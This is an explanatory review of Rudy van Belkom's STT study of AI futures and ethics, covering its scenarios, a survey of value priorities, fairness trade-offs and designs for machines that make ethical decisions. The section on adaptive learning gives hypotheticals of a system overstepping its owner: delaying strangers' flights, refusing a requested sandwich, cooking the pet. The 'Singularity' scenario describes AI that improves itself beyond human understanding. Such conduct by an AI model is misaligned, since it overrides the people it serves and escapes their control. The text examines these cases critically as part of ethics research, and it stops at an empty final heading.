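# Rudy van Belkom's STT study on ethics in the design process of AI

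## What was the study, how was it made and which futures did it sketch?

Between 2019 and 2020, the Dutch futures researcher Rudy van Belkom led an 18-month study of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) for the Netherlands Study Centre for Technology Trends (STT, short for Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek). STT published the results in three volumes. "Submarines don't swim" (Part I) covers the technology, "Computer says no" (Part II) covers possible futures, and "AI no longer has a plug" (Part III) covers ethics and the way people design AI systems. The main argument, made in Part III, is that ethical guidelines do not specify what a programmer should build, so ethics has to be part of the design itself.

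The Dutch Royal Institute of Engineers set up STT in 1968 as an independent foundation for long-range studies of technology and society. Government and business fund it. Its board has more than sixty members, according to the trade publication Computable. They come from the top of Dutch government, companies, research and civil-society organisations, and have a say in what STT studies.

Van Belkom came to the subject from marketing. According to the biographical note in his *AI no longer has a plug*, he has a master's degree in brand, design and reputation management, and in his thesis on what makes people accept radically new technologies, he found that trust plays a crucial role. Before joining STT, he studied the use of science fiction in futures research at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, and taught trend research. His interests in acceptance and science fiction both influenced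 the study, in which public acceptance is one of the four forces behind the scenarios and experts wrote science fiction in the scenario workshops.

Van Belkom asks the same question in all three volumes: "What is the impact of AI on decision-making in the future?" He focuses on decisions because AI, unlike earlier technologies, works more and more autonomously, so people hand over more and more choices to it. He describes human decisions as a mix of factual knowledge and the perceptions and ambitions of the people involved, who often disagree even about the facts. Automation might add some objectivity. He wanted to find out how far AI can take over such decisions and how far people should let it. He mostly uses "AI" to mean machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

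The plug in the title goes back to *Duikboten zwemmen niet*, the 2019 Dutch edition of Part I, where van Belkom wrote that technology often no longer has a plug, so nobody can simply pull it out. He also argues there that AI may become the first technology to determine its own development, which makes it more important than ever to settle the conditions for that development beforehand. In *The dreams, the nightmares and the interesting middle ground*, an Innovation Origins interview from after the study, he said that the only way to control AI fully is not to use it, which he did not think realistic. A company can still switch off a single model, but van Belkom seems to mean AI that runs through so many processes that no single switch could turn it all off.

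### Three parts, three ways of looking ahead

Each volume uses a different method from futures research and looks further ahead than the one before. Part I forecasts the most realistic course of the technology over the next 0 to 10 years. For this, Van Belkom read the literature and interviewed 40 experts, including AI researchers, neuroscientists, psychologists and specialists in public administration. He did this work between January and June 2019, as Computable reported. The title comes from a comparison he used there: submarines do not swim like fish and aeroplanes do not fly like birds, so why should computers think like people?

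He also gave three non-technical reasons why human-level AI is so hard to build. Nobody knows exactly how human intelligence works, concepts such as consciousness lack a definition, and people keep changing the standard for what they call intelligent. Some of his experts thought human-level AI was imminent and others put it almost 200 years away, so a single prediction would have had little value.

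Part II therefore uses scenario planning, with a horizon of 10 to 20 years. A scenario describes a possible future without predicting it. STT's director, Patrick van der Duin, recalls in the foreword that the oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s, when, unlike its competitors, it had allowed for a rise in the oil price. STT held four workshops with 30 experts for the AI scenarios.

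Part III looks 20 to 30 years ahead and uses backcasting, which means choosing a desired future and then working back to what is needed to reach it. STT sent an online questionnaire to experts, administrators and students, and more than 100 people filled it in.

For this last step, van Belkom had planned in Part I to combine round-table talks with a Delphi study, which questions experts in several rounds and feeds the group's answers back to them. By Part II only the round tables were left, and in Part III the questionnaire replaced them. He gives no reason for the change, though the Dutch lockdown of spring 2020 may have contributed. People at a round table can argue their way towards a shared picture of the future, while a questionnaire records what each of them already prefers. Part III presents the respondents' priorities and a set of proposals for designers, but it lacks the second half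 of a backcast, a dated path from a desired state of affairs around 2045 back to what should be in place by, say, 2030.

Part I announced time horizons of 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 20 years, which the later volumes extended to 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30. Van Belkom says he intends the numbers to help people think beyond the present, not as claims about particular years.

A think tank of twelve people advised throughout the study. Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, then at the scientific publisher Elsevier and later at the consultancy Kearney, chaired it. The university members were Frank van Harmelen (knowledge representation), Marijn Janssen (ICT and governance) and Leendert van Maanen (psychological methods, later human-centred AI). Bernard ter Haar and Marieke van Putten came from government. Marc Burger of Capgemini, Fred Herrebout of T-Mobile and Maarten Stol of the AI company BrainCreators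 represented business. The other members were Klamer Schutte of the research organisation TNO, Jelmer de Ronde of SURF, which runs ICT services for Dutch education and research, and van der Duin. None of the twelve held a post in ethics, which is odd for a study that ends with ethics, but for Part III van Belkom also drew on outsiders such as Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology in Delft.

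### Four drivers

Futures researchers often build scenarios from a cross of two axes, for instance narrow against general AI and controllable against autonomous technology, which gives four quadrants and so four futures. Van Belkom, in *De computer zegt nee* (the Dutch edition of Part II), found two oppositions too few for AI. He collected contradictions from the interviews for Part I, such as explainable against unexplainable AI and surveillance by governments against surveillance by companies. With the think tank he then boiled them down to four "drivers", broad social forces that no single organisation controls:

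- Strategic interests: how much governments and companies expect to gain from AI, in money, political control or independence.
- Availability of resources: whether there is enough knowledge, training data, computing power, energy and open-source software. Money alone does not guarantee these.
- Performance: how far AI does a task better than a person.
- Acceptance: how willing most groups in society are to leave decisions to AI.

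The study uses what futures researchers call a morphological field, which works like a mixing desk with a slider for each driver. The drivers affect one another. Without strategic interests there is no investment and so no resources, while proven performance raises acceptance and a bad accident lowers it. The slider positions describe the run-up to a scenario rather than its outcome, so a society can start out very willing to trust AI and end up in revolt against it, as happens in two of the five scenarios.

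The table gives the positions as van Belkom describes them for each scenario, in rising order of how much AI there is.

| Scenario | Strategic interests | Resources | Performance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Over | abandoned | low | far below expectations | none left |
| The winner takes all | very high | limited | limited | low |
| Privacy for sale | very high | high | better than people, but only at specialist tasks | very high |
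| Robot Rights | high | very high | equal to people, with different strengths | fairly low |
| The Singularity is here | high | very high | beyond people in every domain | very high |

If each slider could only be set high or low, there would be sixteen combinations. Van Belkom calls his five futures the most dominant directions and does not explain why he left out the others. For example, he omits a world in which the public is eager to hand over decisions but data, computing power or energy runs short.

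The workshops added detail about daily life, and each covered one domain: health and care, safety and security, politics and government, or work and income. Using a method called science fiction prototyping, participants wrote a story together, guided by set questions that included what the worst and best outcomes would be, what people should have done differently and which fears had proved unfounded. Van Belkom then sorted the ideas into the five scenarios and opened each scenario with an invented news article dated 16 December 2035.

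The value of the results depends on the participants' imagination, and the groups were small. The study lists six participants for the health workshop, three of them from STT and none with a clinical job title. Four members of the think tank that had helped set the drivers also took part in the workshops.

### Five scenarios

In the Game Over scenario, AI disappears. Developers had assumed that data, computing power and energy would always be sufficient, and had made large promises to win funding. The systems never learned to tell cause from correlation. After fatal accidents with self-driving cars and military drones, the public turned away from AI, companies withdrew their money and governments ended subsidies. This brought on a new "AI winter", a period without interest or funding. Lung specialists again read every X-ray, including the obvious ones, and the shortage of care staff continues.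 Firefighters still go into burning forests. One early warning signal is a 2018 *Financial Times* headline, "Artificial Intelligence: Winter is coming". Van Belkom does not treat this as a happy ending for people who fear AI, since human errors in diagnosis, in court and in traffic continue.

"The winner takes all" describes an AI arms race. Governments invest heavily in AI because they fear dependence on foreign companies and interference by foreign states, and for the same reason they insist on human control. Their rules keep data scarce. They also require systems to be explainable, which limits performance because the most capable systems are the hardest to explain. AI remains a tool that assists people. In politics, administrators may depart from the system's advice but must justify doing so, and officials increasingly manipulate the data to get the answer they want. Society splits into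 "cans", who can still make up their own minds, and "cannots", who follow whatever the assistant recommends. One warning signal from 2018 is a report by the Dutch business broadcaster RTL Z on how China was far ahead in the AI race. In this scenario, the single winner will not be the Netherlands, and Dutch talent will leave.

In Privacy for sale, the public hands over its data without much thought and everyone automates whatever they can. AI replaces taxi drivers, doctors and judges at specialist tasks. Care becomes cheaper and even more humane, because staff have time for patients again, but insurers charge more to people who keep their data private, which only the well-off can afford. Poorer people start to live more healthily than the rich, because their premiums depend on it. Policy comes from systems that analyse citizens' behaviour, which van Belkom calls an "algocracy", and minorities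 about whom there is little data become invisible. The police lock people up for crimes they might commit. As a warning signal, he cites a 2019 headline in the newspaper *AD* about 23 million Chinese who were not allowed to travel because they had too few "points".

In Robot Rights, scientists stop trying to copy human intelligence and instead build machines whose strengths complement those of people. People and machines work as equals, and the Dutch Supreme Court recognises intelligent machines as legal persons to settle who pays for damage. Owners are no longer liable for accidents with their self-driving cars. But when a system's mistake causes a flood, blaming the machine does not undo the harm. Some people work as psychiatrists for AI systems or as lawyers who defend them. One of the signals for this scenario is that a Dutch research project on hybrid intelligence, the combination of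 human and machine thinking, received 19 million euros in August 2019. Van Belkom writes that this brings legal personhood for AI closer. That is a stretch, since a grant for research on cooperation does not change the legal status of AI.

The workshops yielded few ideas for this scenario. Participants could imagine keeping or losing control, but had little to say about sharing it. This is perhaps the most useful finding of the exercise, because systems that share decisions with people are the ones where someone has to work out who is responsible for what.

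In the last scenario, The Singularity is here, AI reaches human level and then improves itself in a rapid loop until it is far beyond human understanding. Crime is at a record low, the gap between rich and poor has narrowed, wars have stopped and everyone gets a basic income. But the system enforces a healthy life and weighs the cost of a patient's last six months against the benefit. Human contact becomes a luxury, so people keep working to pay for restaurants with a human cook. Some have the chip under their skin removed illegally and lose all their rights. The warning signals include a 2019 headline in the newspaper *Trouw* that robots will do everything better than people in a thousand years, although the scenario is set in 2035.

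All the signals are headlines from 2016 to 2019, with no measure of which scenario was becoming more likely. They show little more than that each scenario had some basis in the news at the time.

### The middle ground and "narrow AI everywhere"

Van Belkom expected the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. He told Innovation Origins that "both extremes will not come true" and that the scenarios in between were the interesting ones. In Part II he had been more careful about the upper extreme, writing that, according to experts, AI beyond human intelligence could not yet be ruled out. He thought the Netherlands was heading for the third scenario. In his view, the government's AI action plan of October 2019 came from an urge to automate, gave too little thought to the consequences and relied too much on a single line of development.

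Van Belkom therefore expects the danger to come from "Narrow AI everywhere" rather than "General AI gone bad", the usual fear that one machine will outgrow human intelligence and take over. He argues that powerful specialised systems can produce something intelligent simply by being connected. His example is a city full of sensors, where linked systems make decisions without a person in between. An invented AI developer uses the phrase "Narrow AI everywhere" in one of Part II's 2035 news stories, and Van Belkom uses it as his own in Part III.

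With such links, errors reinforce themselves. Suppose data show that black men return to prison more often, partly because of how the police have worked. An algorithm that keeps them in prison longer on those grounds produces new figures that seem to confirm its judgment. Van Belkom argues that connecting that system to others can create something like a caste system, in which people are sorted by their data and can hardly climb out. A human supervisor at the end of the chain may have little influence left, because nobody can trace the basis for the decision.

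At the end of 2026, nine years before the date on the invented news stories, the performance slider has already moved a long way. METR (November 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks, but the results largely contradict the premise of Game Over, that the technology disappoints. Funding could still collapse for another reason.

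The "Winner takes all" scenario has held up better, including its odd combination of rivalry and public insistence on human control. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" that after Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China spoke in its account of keeping it "always under human control".

"Narrow AI everywhere" has only partly held up. Van Belkom assumed in Privacy for sale that AI would stay limited to separate specialisms, but the leading models of 2026 can do many kinds of work. His worry about connecting many systems applies just as well to large teams of general-purpose agents. The upper extreme is also harder to dismiss than it was in 2020. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many others,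 still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

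## Why did van Belkom think ethical guidelines were not enough?

Van Belkom wrote Part III when ethical guidelines for AI were multiplying. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had published 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle sometimes interpreted it differently. On transparency, some organisations wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted to know the system's limits or how much money had been invested in it. Van Belkom used this study along with a 2020 analysis of 36 prominent guidelines by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which found much the same pattern.

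His main example is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems: human oversight, safety and technical robustness, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. The group considers all seven equally important and expects them to support one another. The guidelines are non-binding, as the EU AI Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* confirms.

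Van Belkom largely accepts the content of these guidelines but complains that they don't show developers how to put them into practice. In the foreword to his volume, Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, who chaired the think tank, calls them "feel good principles", because nobody is against privacy or fair results. She gives the example of a transparent algorithm. Transparency could mean publishing the entire code, sometimes terabytes of it, which only a few specialists can read, or explaining the design choices, data and side effects in plain language. A guideline that only requires transparency leaves that choice to whoever builds the system.

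Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, also found that it is often unclear how organisations should implement ethical principles. The ETH count provides further support that van Belkom does not use. Only 3 of the 84 documents addressed developers or designers in particular, although another 27 addressed several groups at once.

### What respondents put first

Van Belkom doubted that people find all the principles equally important. In STT's questionnaire for the backcast, 108 experts, administrators and students ranked seven principles from 1 (low priority) to 7 (high priority).

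| Principle in the questionnaire | Average rank | Closest EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| People staying in control | 4.81 | Human agency and oversight |
| Protecting personal data | 4.80 | Privacy and data governance |
| Fighting inequality | 4.67 | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Making human choices more efficient | 3.88 | none |
| Explainability | 3.77 | Transparency |
| Settling accountability | 3.34 | Accountability |
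| Improving the country's international position in AI | 2.73 | none |

If people had no preference, every principle would average about 4. Human control leads privacy by so little that a single respondent could have erased the lead by swapping the two. Efficiency and explainability are also too close to separate. The gap of 0.79 between fighting inequality and efficiency is more reliable, because if 108 people ranked the principles at random, two averages would seldom differ by more than about 0.6.

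Van Belkom also compared the three groups. Experts were more willing to take risks with AI, let systems make decisions autonomously and accept a wider margin of uncertainty. Relatively many administrators wanted the country to do everything it could to get ahead in AI, even if this caused international tensions. Students worried more about their privacy. He does not give the size of each group, the scores behind these differences or any significance test. The Dutch edition, STT's *AI heeft geen stekker meer*, has the same averages, also without group sizes. Group sizes matter for the overall ranking too. If most respondents were students, they may be the reason privacy ranked high.

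The ranking is poor evidence for or against the EU's claim that its requirements are equally important. Two of the seven items have no counterpart in the EU guidelines, and the questionnaire omits two EU requirements, safety and the well-being of society and the environment. Respondents also had to put the principles in order, so those who agreed with the expert group could not say so. And a vote on priorities cannot refute the group's claim, which was about what trustworthy AI requires.

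Van Belkom has better evidence from other survey questions, which asked respondents to weigh two principles against each other. Privacy and equality both ranked high, but most respondents would rather keep control of their data than give it up to fight inequality. They were split on explainability. Some thought nobody should use a system whose results they cannot understand, and about as many did not mind as long as the system performed as expected. A large majority wanted strict regulation to keep control of AI, even if it slowed the technology down.

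These answers come from a small group that STT approached itself. Waag Futurelab's *Een maatschappelijke onderzoeksagenda voor AI* (2024) used a representative sample of 1,327 people to find out which AI topics the Dutch public wants to prioritise. But the high score for human control fits later polling. In KPMG's *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025), a Dutch survey, 83% to 84% of respondents wanted a person to stay involved in AI's decisions and the law to keep AI systems under human control.

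### Can good design remove the conflicts?

A value trade-off arises when serving one value means giving up some of another. Van Belkom objects that the EU guidelines have only one short paragraph on trade-offs, with instructions for developers to evaluate and document them but no guidance on how to weigh them.

Van Belkom describes several trade-offs that developers run into. Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, can be very accurate, but nobody can trace exactly how such a system reaches a decision. Linear regression, which adds up the input variables with fixed weights, is rigid but easy to explain, so some people choose it even when they know the real relationship is not a straight line. Protecting privacy can also make a system less accurate. A shop predicts purchases better if it adds demographic data to its customers' buying history, but collecting those data may violate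 the customers' privacy.

Making a model fairer can also make it less accurate. A lender may leave postcodes out of a credit model so that they cannot stand in for ethnicity. But a postcode can also carry legitimate information, for example about job security, and without it the model makes more mistakes, which can make it less safe.

Van Belkom does not measure any of these losses. The accuracy the lender loses by leaving out the postcode depends on what else is in the data. If other variables are also correlated with ethnicity, leaving it out may not make the decisions much fairer either.

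Maarten Stol of BrainCreators, a member of the think tank, argues in a guest contribution that compromise is unavoidable. Machine learning picks up the general trend in data, so it is never right 100% of the time. To get closer to 100%, developers build more complex systems, which makes individual decisions harder to trace. Safety therefore comes at the expense of accountability, and Stol thinks existing technology can never avoid this completely. He sees similar conflicts, such as between robustness and the environment, because training and maintaining systems takes energy. He concludes that developers will not be able to put all the guidelines into practice. However, he is less critical of the expert group than van Belkom is, and thinks the guidelines do make clear that the requirements can clash.

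Jeroen van den Hoven, the Delft professor of ethics and technology, rejects the idea that designers have to accept such conflicts. In his view, a trade-off exists only once people experience it in practice, and the task of innovation is to prevent that. This is the starting point of value-sensitive design, in which designers make values explicit as early as possible and look for a design that serves them together. In an example from elsewhere in Part III, several hospitals can train a diagnostic system on their combined data without the data leaving any hospital building. This gives the system more data to learn from, and patients keep much more of their privacy than if a technology company held all the records. Van Belkom similarly argues that coronavirus apps do not have to sacrifice privacy to work.

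Van den Hoven's reply is a useful corrective because a team that accepts a trade-off too early stops looking for a better design. But it works only for conflicts that come from how a system is built, and some conflicts follow from arithmetic instead.

### The fairness problem in numbers

Van Belkom's example is software that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found it to be biased against people with darker skin. He asks whether a fair version would give the same percentage of black and white people a high risk score, or give people with the same risk the same score regardless of race. He states that different mathematical definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied at the same time.

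For this he cites only a 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues, but the original proofs are older. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2016) contains one. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) contains another, which shows that several common fairness criteria cannot all hold when one group reoffends more often than the other.

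Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In each group, a test flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the test flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All people the test flags (70% of them correctly) | 500 | 300 |
| People the test flags wrongly | 150 | 90 |
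| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders the test flags wrongly | 30% | about 13% |

The first two measures are the same for both groups. But a person who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. The developer could try to make the rate of wrong flags among such people equal as well, at 30% in both groups. Group B would then have 210 wrong flags and 210 correct ones, so a flag would be right only half the time in group B, compared with 70% of the time in group A.

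Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores between 0 and 1. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in both groups, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend, for example. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. If a test is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of reoffenders in it. Call the average score of non-reoffenders x and that of reoffenders y. In the example, 500x + 500y = 500 for group A, and 700x + 300y = 300 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which requires a test that never makes a mistake. Any real test therefore violates at least one of the conditions, unless both groups reoffend equally often.

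Van den Hoven could answer that designers should look beyond the test. If a flag led to help with housing or work instead of a longer sentence, a wrong flag would do much less harm. Police work may also have distorted the reoffending rates, as in van Belkom's prison example. But as long as the measured rates differ, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the word "fairness" in a guideline does not settle it. Van Belkom fears that the decision falls to the programmer by default. He also does not think one definition of fairness would work for every case, because a definition that suits a court may not suit a job application, and views of what is fair change over time.

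This is his strongest argument, but it applies mainly to vague guidelines. A guideline for courts could specify which kind of error judges should keep equally common across groups.

### Checklists and ethics boards

Van Belkom also objects that many requirements cannot be measured. Developers can express accuracy as a percentage, but nobody knows what 70% transparency would mean, or whether 100% would be desirable. He cites a 2018 study by Microsoft Research in which too much transparency overloaded people with information and made it harder to detect and correct a model's errors. In a 2020 follow-up study, visual explanations of machine learning models gave people misplaced trust, even when the researchers had manipulated the data and the explanation did not match reality.

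Several organisations had tried to make the principles more practical with checklists and impact assessments, such as the Data Ethics Decision Aid of the Utrecht Data School. These include questions such as whether all groups of citizens are represented in the data and who is still missing. Van Belkom grants that such questions can expose biases and help an organisation account for its choices. But a team can tick every item without fully meeting it, and the lists are for evaluating a system, not for working out how to build it. Part III came out on 30 June 2020, and in July the European Commission published a self-assessment checklist to go with the EU guidelines, the kind of tool he had just criticised.

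Van Belkom's last objection concerns companies' motives. In 2019, Google set up an external advisory council to check that the company followed its own AI principles, and disbanded it after a week. The immediate cause was a row over one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and her views on LGBT rights. Van Belkom asks why Google wanted a council at all. Google had set it up after protests, including from its own employees, against Project Dragonfly, a search engine for China that left out results the authorities did not want. According to experts he refers to, companies use such boards and guidelines to avoid regulation, which is known as ethics washing. The boards have no real power, so the companies do not have to change anything. Jobin and colleagues mention the same suspicion about the private sector's role in AI ethics.

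The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it. Google's council lasted a week, which is too short to tell whether it would have changed anything at the company. Van Belkom himself mentions that Microsoft and Amazon had asked the US government to regulate facial recognition, which does not fit well with a plan to avoid regulation.

He also has no measurements of whether guidelines change what developers do. He quotes James Vincent of the technology site The Verge, who wrote that ethics boards and charters "aren't changing how companies operate", but that is a journalist's judgment. More recently, *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, 2026) collects technical and organisational measures for putting ethical principles into practice in six European use cases, along with the difficulties organisations may meet and the resources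 they need. This is much closer to what van Belkom found lacking in 2020. Testing whether it changes what developers build would require comparing teams that use such guidance with teams that do not.

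## Can an AI system be built to make ethical decisions itself?

The checklists that van Belkom criticised mostly deal with how people develop a system, for instance whether they have anonymised the data. He wanted to know how the system itself could make responsible decisions once it is in use. He used the example of the Fairphone, a smartphone designed to be fair to the environment and to the people who make it. The phone shows that a design can combine values, but it doesn't show that its operating system could make an ethical decision.

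Van Belkom distinguishes three approaches to building an AI system that makes ethical decisions itself. In static learning, programmers write ethical rules into the system beforehand. In adaptive learning, the system infers human values from human behaviour. In intuitive learning, the system weighs several goals in each situation, using weights that people have set.

### Static learning

If a programmer tells a self-driving car only to get from A to B as quickly as possible, the literal solution is a straight line at 200 miles an hour. The programmer therefore has to add traffic rules, safety and all the exceptions. Van Belkom counts value-sensitive design as static learning because its designers settle the values early and build them in. "Learning" is an odd word for this, since the system only follows instructions.

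People can read and debate such rules before a product goes on sale. Inspectors can award a quality mark, and it is fairly clear when a company has broken a rule, so a regulator can hold it responsible.

The main drawback is that rules have exceptions. A car may not run a red light, but it should if that is the only way to avoid hitting a group of people. Leon Kester, a TNO researcher whom van Belkom quotes, gives the example of a security robot that has orders not to hurt people but has to prevent a terrorist attack. Designers also cannot foresee every use of a technology. When engineers developed GPS for aerospace, nobody expected it to end up as a phone app. It is also unclear whether a system with a quality mark would need a new one after every update.

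The red light is a weaker example than it looks, because a programmer could rank avoiding a collision above obeying traffic lights. But if running the light creates a small risk for a cyclist coming from the side, the rule has to specify how much risk to one person is acceptable to protect the others, which requires the programmer to weigh goals. Fixed rules still work for simpler matters. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* mentions capping a car's speed at the local limit, which guarantees part of road safety but is not enough for more complex situations.

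### Adaptive learning

Adaptive learning separates the goal function, the formula for what a system should maximise, from the system's ability to solve problems. Developers can then combine a practical goal, such as arriving quickly, with an ethical one, such as safety. Van Belkom bases his account on the AI researcher Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who set out three principles in a 2017 TED talk:

- The system's only goal is to realise human values as fully as possible.
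- At first, the system does not know exactly what those values are.
- Human behaviour gives it information about them.

Such a system can learn what is right in a particular context, including when values conflict. Van Belkom adds that it need not copy bad behaviour, because it learns from society as a whole. If people sometimes steal because they cannot afford to send their children to school, the system would learn to help them find another way to pay for it. This is optimistic, because the same behaviour also fits the conclusion that it is acceptable for poor parents to steal, and observation alone does not show which conclusion is correct.

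Another difficulty is that a system has to serve everyone, not just its user. If someone has a meeting on his wife's birthday, the system might delay the flight of the person he is meeting so that the couple can go out to dinner, which upsets the plans of everyone on board. A robot chef might refuse to make its owner a ham sandwich because people elsewhere are hungrier. Or, if there is no meat in the fridge, it might cook the cat because it ranks food above a pet's sentimental value. Van Belkom objects that nobody has specified in advance what is good or bad, so people give up much of their control and find it hard to intervene.

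Russell's second principle partly solves the problem in the cat example, because a robot that is unsure how much a pet matters has a good reason to ask before cooking it. A harder problem is that behaviour is a poor guide to values. Aliman and Kester (2019) point out in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* that cognitive biases distort people's choices, which therefore do not always reflect what increases their well-being. A system that learns from people's late-night clicks, for example, may learn very little about what they want from life.

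### Intuitive learning

Van Belkom prefers intuitive learning, which also uses a goal function, but one in which people weight each goal by its usefulness to society. The system then works out which action scores best in the situation. He hopes this combines the control of fixed rules with the flexibility of learning. A driver does something similar by driving below a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour in heavy traffic or bad weather.

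The approach is closely associated with Kester. In 2019, Elands, Huizing, Kester and colleagues at TNO proposed it in the journal *Militaire Spectator* as a way to keep military systems under human control. They used the same example as van Belkom, a car that has to balance travel time, comfort, safety and the environment.

The numbers in this table are only an illustration. Each route has a score between 0 and 1 for each goal, and higher is better.

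| Goal | Route A | Route B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Comfort | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Environment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The car multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. With the first set of weights, route A gets 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.74 and route B gets 0.67, so the car takes A. With the second set, A gets 0.62 and B gets 0.76, so it takes B. The routes tie if time and safety count for a third each and comfort and the environment for a sixth each. The car calculates correctly every time, but people made the ethical choice when they set the weights, before the car set off.

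A weighted sum also lets a good score on one goal make up for a terrible score on another. Suppose a route C scores 1.0 for time and comfort, 0.7 for the environment and only 0.2 for safety. With the first set of weights, it gets 0.73 and beats route B, although it is dangerous. Elands and colleagues suggest the option of hard-coding some rules as a "red line", which would prevent this. They admit this may rule out solutions that score better, but expect people to trust the system more. With a minimum of 0.5 for safety, the car would exclude route C.

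Somebody also has to produce the scores, which means deciding, for example, whether a safe route is one that protects the passenger or one that protects pedestrians. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) lists measuring utility as a well-established problem, for instance because some pleasures may be "higher" than others.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, proposed a version in which each person has their own weights:

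U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Here s is the situation before an action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Cᵢ is a group of measurable factors, such as those that make up safety. The function fₙᵢ describes how person n's appreciation changes as those factors change, and wₙᵢ is the weight that person n gives them. Each person's weights add up to 1. If one person held the first set of weights in the table and another the second, route A would get 0.74 + 0.62 = 1.36 and route B 0.67 + 0.76 = 1.43, so the car would take B. People would have to agree on which factors may count, how to add them up and how to check the result afterwards, but not on the weights. They would also have to update the function regularly, much as they hold elections.

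### From "Ethics by Design" to "Designing for Ethics"

Van Belkom concludes that an AI system should be able to weigh ethical considerations itself, and that ethics should not literally be part of the design. He therefore wants to replace the term "Ethics by Design" with "Designing for Ethics". His closing essay gives an example from the pandemic, when the norm was to keep a distance. If someone fell down the stairs, he would still try to catch them. People can live with rules because they adapt them to the situation, and he wants AI to do the same. If that proves impossible, he writes, perhaps people should not want to use AI systems at all.

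Van Belkom's preferred method is more limited. The car in the example does not judge whether safety matters more than time. Elands and colleagues insist that a system must never change its own goal function, and they want it to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information. The system applies human judgments to situations nobody foresaw, without forming its own. That makes the method safer, but it does not yet produce the morally intuitive machine described in the closing essay.

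Van Belkom hopes that hybrid AI, which combines neural networks for recognising patterns with formal logic for reasoning, will make ethical decisions by AI possible. In 2020 he wrote that the technology was not advanced enough. Werkhoven (2022), in *Towards Digital Life*, TNO's vision of AI in 2032, still called hybrid AI a precondition for responsible use, because a system that cannot reason cannot explain its choices or weigh ethical values. As of late 2026, leading language models can reason through a problem in words without a separate logic component, so they already have much of the ability that hybrid AI was meant to provide.

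Logic does not supply the values an AI system reasons from. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) translates Immanuel Kant's ethics into a formal logic of obligations and uses a theorem prover, a program that checks what follows from given premises, to reach moral judgments. The system did better than two earlier attempts to automate Kant's ethics, but its author still had to choose that ethics as the starting point.

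### Do the three moral theories fit?

Van Belkom links his proposals to three traditional ethical theories. In duty ethics, or deontology, an action is right if it follows a principle, whatever the result. In consequentialism, whether an action is right depends on its results, and in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian version the best action brings the most happiness to the most people. In virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, the right action is what a person of good character would do.

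He illustrates the difference with a car that cannot brake in time to avoid a group of people on a crossing. Swerving would kill the passenger. A consequentialist would swerve, because one death is better than several. A duty ethicist could defend driving on, because swerving means actively killing someone. On van Belkom's reading of virtue ethics, a car that could have intervened and did not would lack virtue.

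At the end of the volume, van Belkom pairs guidelines and standards with duty ethics, bringing conflicting values together with consequentialism, and systems that make responsible decisions with virtue ethics. The pairings are a useful reminder that a project needs all three activities, but they don't hold up philosophically. The EU guidelines require benefit to society and the environment, which is a matter of consequences, and the Kantian program shows that developers can build duty ethics into a system as well as into a guideline.

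The last pairing, of intuitive learning with virtue ethics, is the least convincing. Intuitive learning picks the action with the highest utility, which makes it a clear example of consequentialism. Aristotle held that people acquire virtue through practice and keep working on their character, whereas Kester's system is not allowed to change its goals.

The theories also overlap more than the scheme suggests. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a utility function can express rules, for instance by giving a very low value to any action that breaks one. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) treats maximising utility as one duty among others, so an agent may choose the most useful action only from those its other duties allow. The red line of Elands and colleagues has the same structure.

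Van Belkom has better support for his claim that a system should consider the action, its consequences and whoever performs it. Aliman and Kester make the same argument in both of their 2019 papers. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) adds evidence from psychology that people's moral judgments draw on all three.

### Eckersley's objection

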